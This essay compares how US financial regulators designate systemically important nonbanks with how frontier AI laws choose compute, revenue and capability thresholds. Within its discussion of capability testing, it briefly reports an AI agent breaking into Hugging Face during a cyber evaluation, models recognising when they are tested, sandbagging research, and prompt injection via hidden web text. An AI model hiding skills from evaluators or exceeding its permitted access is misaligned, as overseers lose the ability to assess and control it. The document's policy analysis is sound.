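The 2026 proposal sets a higher standard for designating a company than for regulating an activity. The Council could begin work on an activity that posed a "risk" of significant damage to the broader economy, but to designate a company it would need to find a "threat" of severe damage. The Council reasons that Congress must have meant different things by "risk" and "threat" because it used them in different parts of the Act.

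The Council presents designation as the fallback if regulators do not deal with a risk, but it could not designate a company whose failure would do significant but not severe damage. In that case, it could ask the regulator again, make a public recommendation or go to Congress, but the company could carry on as before.

The size of the gap is unclear because the Council gives no figure, such as a fall in output or lending, for either kind of damage. It asked the public how to recognize "severe" damage. It defends the higher standard by arguing that it has many other tools and should save designation for the greatest dangers.

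In 2023, the Council rejected the word "severe" as too restrictive, partly because the Act tells it to respond to "emerging threats", which may not look severe yet. Its standard instead focused on whether the financial system could still support economic activity. That may be easier to show in court than damage to the economy itself, which was one of the points on which the Council lost to MetLife.

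### Why each administration can start again

A new President appoints a Treasury Secretary, who can block any designation, and over time replaces many of the Council's other members. Because Congress left the main terms undefined, the Council can then rewrite its guidance by majority vote, without a change in the law.

The Council must invite public comment before changing the guidance, under a rule it adopted in March 2019. The 2023 version took from April to November and drew 47 comment letters, including 13 from advocacy groups and 17 from investment managers, insurers and groups representing them.

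In 2023 the Council moved its method for analysing risks, including the new meaning of "threat", into a separate document, the Analytic Framework, which the comment rule does not cover. A later Council could withdraw that document without seeking public comment. The 2026 proposal would move the analysis back into the main guidance, so the next Council would have to seek comment before changing it.

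Rewriting the guidance also takes time that the Council could spend reviewing companies. The 2023 guidance took effect in January 2024, about a year before the next change of administration, and the Council's review of MetLife had taken longer than that. Even if the Council had designated a company by January 2025, the Council under the new administration could have considered removing the designation at the next annual review.

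Stricter guidance can prevent even a willing Council from designating a company, because every extra step the Council promises to take gives the company another opportunity to argue in court, as MetLife did, that the Council broke its promise. Looser guidance makes a designation possible, but no guidance can make a Treasury Secretary vote for one.

The present Council does not seem to expect many reviews. It estimates that providing information under its proposal would take a total of 20 hours a year, assuming one company responds, though MetLife's submissions must have taken far longer.

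The Council approved the proposal unanimously, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026), and took comments until 14 May. In July, Treasury staff briefed members on those comments, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury said work on a final version would continue. The department's account of the September meeting covers market monitoring, household finances and bank supervision, but not the guidance. No final version had appeared in news coverage by the end of November, so the 2023 guidance still formally applied.

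### What the FSOC Improvement Act would fix in law

Business groups want Congress to end these reversals. Flood's *FSOC Improvement Act*, a letter to House leaders on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complains that each administration had taken a significantly different approach. The Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds House Passage of FSOC Improvement Act* calls the result "regulatory whiplash".

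The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in September 2025, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 9 February 2026, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Bipartisan FSOC Reform Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

The *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would bar the Council from voting on a proposed designation of an American nonbank until it had consulted the company and its main regulator and found the alternatives to designation "impracticable or insufficient". These alternatives include action by the Council or the regulator, such as new standards under section 120, and a written plan from the company. The Council could waive this requirement in an emergency, as it can already waive the usual notice and hearing.

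Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with the Republican Bill Huizenga, argues that it would make the Council more responsive. Designating a whole company takes so long that it can delay more immediate action, according to *Rep. Foster’s Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The 2023 Council also worried about delay but thought the main cause was waiting for other regulators. Foster's argument is more convincing when the company and its regulator are willing to cooperate.

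The bill could cause less delay than the 2026 proposal. The Council would only have to find that no alternative would be enough, rather than try each one and wait for it to fail. But the company could challenge that finding in court. A judge would then have to decide whether the Council had taken the company's plan seriously, as well as whether the company posed a threat.

The House bill leaves several of the main disputes open. It does not require the Council to weigh costs and benefits or assess the likelihood of distress, and it does not define a threat to financial stability. Future Councils could keep changing their approach to all three. They could also add more obstacles to designation, but they could not return to the 2023 approach of treating designation as an equal option.

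## What triggers obligations for frontier AI today?

Legislators who regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also have to decide what triggers the stricter rules. Most have started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some US states add a test of the developer's revenue. In their own safety policies, AI companies instead use capability thresholds. A company promises extra safeguards when a model demonstrates a specified level of ability, usually in a dangerous field such as hacking or biological weapons.

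### Why compute came first

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the standard approximation is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR gives about the same figure, according to the German trade article *Neu*.

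According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP), so a developer would need roughly 5,300 of them for ten weeks to reach 10^25. They estimate that renting the chips would cost $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap chips and excluding the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

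Heim and Koessler's case for compute depends on a chain of three correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting text, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they malfunction. None of these correlations is tight. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and the harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well the targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

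They still prefer training compute as a first filter, for practical reasons. Developers know the figure early, so they can secure a model against theft while they are training it. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model, whereas one that lowers a benchmark score might not make its model safer. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups.

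Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that regulating by capability would be more direct, but that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results, rather than the compute, should determine which burdensome safeguards the developer needs.

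The first American threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the models from theft and what they found when testing for dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 by the end of 2024, so the order had hardly any practical reach. About 20 models had passed 10^25, the threshold in European law.

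### The European Union: a presumption that developers can contest

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* and the European Commission's *Article 52* set out how a model enters this category:

1. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.
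2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
3. The developer can argue in the notification that this model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The developer has to prove the point, and the Commission decides.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.
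5. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

For step 4, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results in capability tests. The Commission can also consider how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model can therefore qualify because of its reach, even if its abilities are unremarkable. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues,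 2025).

Contesting the presumption does little to delay a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer.

Those duties are to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from attack. They apply to open-source models too. The Act therefore uses compute to decide who must look for systemic risks, while the choice of safeguards depends on what the developer finds. Most developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels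 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

#### Should the EU raise its number?

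The Act defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as new models are released, but the compute threshold is fixed. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold each year, the long-run rate that Heim and Koessler report, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026. A model just above the EU threshold would then have used less than 1 percent as much compute as the largest model.

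*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

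The Commission can change the compute threshold without amending the Act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold" and says that benchmarks should supplement it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change.

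The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amended official text still has the 10^25 threshold in Article 51.

### The US states: compute plus revenue

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

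Newsom then commissioned advice from a group of academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advised legislators to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold, and to ensure that officials can replace the metric as well as update the cutoff.

The law that followed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses two triggers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and the count includes compute used to modify the model later as well as the original training run. A frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must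 also publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York's RAISE Act has also moved toward using revenue. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 relied on how much a developer had spent on compute, but the final version uses revenue of more than $500 million alongside the 10^26 figure. Illinois' SB 315 also considers the developer's revenue.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
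| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption; or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | A model above 10^26 operations | Publish information about new models, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework |
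| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A model above 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A model above 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results |

A revenue test exempts companies that would struggle to afford the heavier paperwork, and officials can check revenue in a company's accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. California would not require a well-funded start-up with $50 million in revenue to publish a safety framework for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model were as capable as those of the largest companies.

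Congress could displace all these laws with a federal one. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In October 2026 New York was still due to apply the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026).

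### How quickly does a fixed number go out of date?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is an improvement of nearly 3 times a year. To find the compute needed after some number of years, divide the original amount by the yearly improvement once for each year:

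**compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (yearly improvement)^t**

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reach that capability later if efficiency improved threefold each year, or twice as fast.

| Years later | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
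| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years at the slower rate, a model with this capability would only just exceed the EU threshold and be far below the one in California and New York. At the faster rate, it would fall below the EU threshold too after about 15 months. These rates describe general performance, so nobody can use them to predict when a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, will take little compute to achieve.

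Chips also improve, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the slower rate of efficiency improvement, this would cut the chip cost of the capability from $70 million to about $4 million in two years. Many more companies could then afford it, most of them with far less than $500 million in revenue.

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise thresholds over time. A threshold meant to catch a specific danger should fall as models need less compute to pose that danger. But if models of a certain size prove to do little harm, or if society learns to defend itself against them, regulators should raise the threshold and concentrate on newer models. Cheaper chips also bring smaller developers over a fixed threshold, which is another reason to raise it.

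The dispute over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is partly about its purpose. The threshold is now too low to identify only the most advanced models, but it may soon be too high to cover every model that could help someone carry out a serious attack.

### Capability that the count leaves out

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon single out the wrong models. She adds that many of the techniques that most improve a model are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos).

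Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute some of these techniques could save:

- **Distillation and similar methods.** A developer trains a new model partly on what an existing one produces, which can cut the compute needed by up to about 10 times. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take only 5 × 10^24.
- **Expansion.** A developer enlarges a model it has already trained instead of starting again, and saves between 20 and 76 percent.
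- **More computing at the time of use.** A model that spends 100 to 1,000 times more computation on its answers can often match one that took about 100 times more compute to train.

Inference compute is the hardest of these for a training threshold to capture, because the developer may decide how much to use after training, and users pay for it with every question. That cost makes it less attractive for a crime that needs millions of answers, but would hardly deter someone who needs one good answer about a weapon.

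Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to keep compute thresholds but adjust the count for techniques that save compute. This would close some gaps, but the measure would lose some of its simplicity, which is one of its main advantages. Officials would have to know how a developer built its model and agree on how much compute each technique had saved.

The experts also disagree about what to count after the main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They found that it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and that developers repeat it too often to report every time. This argument has weakened since 2024, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can now require very large runs. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back what it called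 its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The EU and California both count such training.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on a provider's duties.

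Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for, since a first filter does not have to measure risk precisely. They are right about harmless models that the filter catches, because developers can test them and show that they are harmless. The reply is less convincing for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody has a duty to test them. The EU can correct such a miss by designating the model. SB 53 provides no similar power, although it requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

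### How developers use capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without further safeguards. Most of the leading companies defined these thresholds by capability.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the ideal trigger would be risk itself, meaning how likely and how severe a harm would be. Aviation works this way. Under American rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. A similar limit for AI might bar a model from raising the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

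Nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably for AI. A company that had to stay below the limit would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. In the cyberattack example, experts would work out how criminals might use a model, which skills it would need before the risk passed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The company would then test the model for those skills.

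Under this procedure, the company must state how much risk it accepts. But someone still has to choose the limit, weigh it against the benefits of the technology and decide how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make those choices.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that capability thresholds also direct attention towards sudden catastrophes such as a biological attack. A company could stay below every threshold while its models spread misinformation or discriminate against large numbers of people.

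#### GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of several dangerous fields. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

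On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

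A count of Astra's training operations might have shown officials that the model was large, but it could not have shown that the model's hacking skills in particular called for restrictions. With the test results, OpenAI could restrict those skills and still release the rest of the model.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and chose the safeguards. A company under commercial pressure could move the threshold or interpret its results generously. SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring large developers to publish how they use capability thresholds to identify catastrophic risks. They can also face civil penalties if they do not follow their own frameworks. But the law does not specify where they must set the thresholds.

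### Where capability tests fail

Developers can test a model's capabilities during training, but not before it starts. By the time a test finds a dangerous skill, thieves may be able to steal the model, or the model may already be able to do damage during the test itself. In July 2026 an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Soares reported. The break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, according to the testing organization METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026). A compute threshold can trigger stronger security requirements before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

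The result of a test also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail a hacking task when given a simple instruction but succeed when given the right software tools, examples and several attempts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A test of the model without these improvements would miss this, and a developer that wants to release its model soon has little reason to look for its best performance. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success, since someone may later find a way to make the model succeed.

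Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for humans. A model that recognizes a test could behave more cautiously than in normal use, or hide a skill.

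*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models can hide skills. When the researchers told leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, the models did so while still performing normally on harmless questions. A low score on a dangerous task therefore does not prove that a model lacks the skill, even if its other scores are normal. The experiment does not show that models would hide skills without being told to.

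Developers can reduce these problems by making tests more like real use, bringing in outside testers and training a copy of the model to do well on the dangerous task. Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, so that safeguards apply before a model clearly reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI did something similar in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. A wider margin would catch more models whose skills the tests underestimate, but it would also restrict more models that are safe.

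## How far does the financial experience carry over to AI?

Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California on frontier AI in 2025, used a banking rule to explain how thresholds work. They wrote that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets are "designated" as systemically important. This conflates two powers, because a bank of that size enters the stricter regime automatically, while designation is the Council's vote on one named nonbank.

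Finance offers two different precedents for AI. The bank rule is a precedent for an automatic compute threshold, which companies can predict but which depends on only one number. Designation is closer to the European Commission's power to single out a model below the EU's compute threshold.

The California report's advice is better than its example. The report describes four things an AI threshold could measure: the developer (such as its headcount or revenue), the cost of building the model, its test results, and the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it). Legislators can choose the measure that fits their purpose, such as revenue to protect start-ups or tests of a dangerous skill to prevent its misuse. Purpose matters in finance too, where total assets are a reasonable way to spare small banks paperwork but were a poor way to find a fragile bank like Silicon Valley Bank.

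### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use finance to argue that the law should cover large AI developers, whatever models they build and however people use them. They cite Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz's work on nonbanks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators can approve one drug at a time because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its own processes fail. A company that runs a model for hundreds of millions of people likewise has to keep defending it against new attacks, such as text hidden on a web page that tricks an AI agent into revealing a user's data.

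Some dangers also come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows about them. Each might pass its own safety test, but together they could be dangerous. AIG had a similar problem in 2008, when its swaps and its securities lending each made the other's losses harder to manage. A foreign government could also steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the developer's internal safety systems, and neither of these dangers comes from a model's properties.

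As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Officials also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Covered developers would report regularly on what their systems can do, and again before any major decision.

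This argument is strong for models that the developer runs on its own computers, but weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and other people can remove the safeguards. An open-weight model is more like the pill that has left the factory, although users can also make it more capable.

The California report, published a few weeks earlier, had advised against generic developer-based thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI might look small by headcount, while a test of total size could catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of spending on AI research largely avoids both problems, but it does not address the report's other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a relatively small developer can build a very influential model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that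 supervising the largest developers will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to this.

Anthropic wants Congress to combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). A dangerous model from a small company would still not be covered.

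### A "systemically important" tier for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows more directly from bank regulation. It proposes a class of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", modelled on global systemically important banks, for developers whose failure or compromise would do wide damage. These developers would need more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on how they use their models internally. They would also prepare plans for shutting down dangerous models, much as large banks plan for their own failure.

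Part of the proposal is a score for how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

**compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Suppose a model has 10^26 FLOP of effective training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5. Multiplying these gives a score of 4 × 10^25. If the developer moves the model into a sealed test environment and its reach drops to 0.01, the score falls to 8 × 10^23, a fiftieth of the original.

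This score improves on compute alone, because the same model becomes riskier as more people and systems depend on it. But the sealed environment may not contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a score like this might have rated their reach as very low. Mehta anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models. Choosing the numbers is a harder problem, because an official who rates a model's autonomy at 0.8 instead of 0.4 doubles its score. Supervisors also argue about the risk of a bank's loans, but they can start from a contract and a payment record.

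Others have used the label "systemically important" without the analysis behind it. Senator Bernie Sanders's draft *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax on "systemically important AI companies", which each company would pay by giving the government half of its shares. A company would qualify if it had more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics, regardless of what would happen if it failed. A maker of warehouse robots could therefore qualify even if its customers could switch to a competitor.

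### Matching the two fields

The three choices that "size versus activity" runs together in finance also arise in AI:

| Choice | In finance | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Total assets | Training compute |
| | A multi-factor score | A set of capability tests |
| What to regulate | The firm | The developer |
| | No close match | The model |
| | An activity, such as mortgage lending | A use, such as screening job applicants |
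| What triggers the rules | An automatic threshold, such as $250 billion | An automatic threshold, such as California's 10^26 operations |
| | A judgement, such as a Council vote | A judgement, such as the Commission's decision to designate a model |

A capability threshold is mainly a better way than compute to measure a model, so it is not equivalent to regulating by activity, even though capability is about what a model can do. Once a model crosses the threshold, the duties apply to it regardless of who uses it or for what purpose. Similarly, the Basel score measures a bank more fully than total assets do, but the surcharge still applies to the whole bank.

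In AI, the counterpart of an activities-based rule, such as a minimum down payment on mortgages, would be a rule for everyone who uses AI to screen job applicants, whether with GPT-6 Astra or a much simpler program.

Some capability measures resemble the Basel score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, to examine whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But a combined number can hide a single dangerous skill. Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 on hacking and 20 in each of four other fields, while another scores 40 in all five. The first averages 34 and the second 40, even though only the first could break into a power company.

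OpenAI avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous field. In that respect its thresholds are closer to the Council's 2012 filter, which a company met if its total assets and any one other measure were high enough.

#### The limits of regulating uses

Tech Policy Press published an argument for basing AI rules on context and data, and using compute at most to trigger closer scrutiny. This approach suits harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring, because a model's training compute has little to do with whether it treats applicants fairly.

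Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that use-based rules can be broader than they look. A 2025 Texas bill would have required companies to assess any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or several other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A more narrowly drafted bill could avoid part of this problem.

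A stronger objection is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will have little chance of noticing. Financial regulators have reached a similar view about banks that use AI. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, a letter from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, calls on authorities to ensure that developers have adequate testing and security before release, so that the authorities do not rely mainly on banks to contain the risks afterwards.

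### A size filter followed by judgement

The Council's 2012 process is a better precedent for compute thresholds than the $250 billion rule, because the Council used numerical thresholds to decide which companies to study, then judged each one individually. The California report likewise concludes that if legislators use training compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some support them, some reject them, and some would accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk.

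A filter is more necessary in AI than in finance because information about a model arrives in stages. The Council could look up a company's assets, debts and derivatives on the same day, but before a model is trained, regulators have little besides compute to go on. Test results come later, and evidence of the model's impact comes only after release.

The filter's mistakes are more serious in AI, however. The Council could ignore a finance company with $5 billion in assets because its failure would barely affect the markets. A model below a compute threshold can still be dangerous, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such thresholds miss a class of highly capable systems. Regulators therefore need a way to reach models below the threshold.

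*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a limited version of this, modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. The AI equivalent would cover developers with models trained on at least 10^26 FLOP, plus any company that officials designate because it has plainly arranged its business to evade the rules. This might not cover a start-up that has built something dangerous with very little compute but was not trying to evade the rules.

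#### Who would do the judging?

The Council could demand confidential data from a company and draw on regulators who already knew the industry. AI evaluators are in a much weaker position. According to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, developers grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time, and there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

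The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation. OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models, define the thresholds or set up the bodies that would assess models.

A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus equity, so an error in one part of the accounts often shows up in another, which helps an auditor find it. Mehta notes that AI capability has no equivalent check. He suggests at least recording how good each test was. An hour of testing by someone who can see inside the model would count in full, while an hour by someone who can only send it questions would count as 0.2 of an hour. The weights are placeholders, but they would prevent a developer from presenting 10,000 hours of superficial testing as thorough.

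The speed of AI development is another obstacle. The Council studied MetLife in depth for more than a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index of about 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed less than five months later. A review as long as MetLife's would often end after the developer had replaced the model. This is a good reason to supervise developers continuously, even if test results determine which safeguards each model needs.

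### A number that goes out of date

Inflation and growth make a bank threshold too low, and raising it solves the problem. A compute threshold catches more unremarkable models as training runs grow, but it also misses more of the dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes both complaints. Raising the threshold would solve the first problem and make the second worse.

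Sanders's bill, by contrast, would lower its threshold over time. The threshold starts at 10^25 operations, and the Treasury would have to adjust it every year to reflect more efficient training. A falling threshold makes sense for a safety rule aimed at one dangerous capability, but less sense for a tax on the biggest companies.

A relative measure does not need updating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Basel score is also relative, so it misses changes that affect every bank equally, and this definition has the same flaw. If all developers make rapid progress, a model that can help someone build a weapon will stop being "frontier" within a year or two, even though it can still provide that help. A relative definition suits a duty to look for new dangers, but a fixed one is better for safeguards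 against dangers regulators already know about.

Someone also needs the legal power to change the measure, which the Federal Reserve lacks for the $250 billion bank threshold. The Institute for Law & AI warned in its comments on a draft of the California report that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete (LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025)). LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points to two obstacles for US agencies. Courts now defer to them less and, under the "major questions" doctrine, expect Congress to clearly authorize the most important decisions. If Congress wants an agency to be able to replace compute with a capability test later, it should say so in the statute.

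Thomas would have the government supervisor set the boundary, rather than the industry body. Established developers would vote in that body and could gain from a boundary that burdened their rivals.

### Staying below the line

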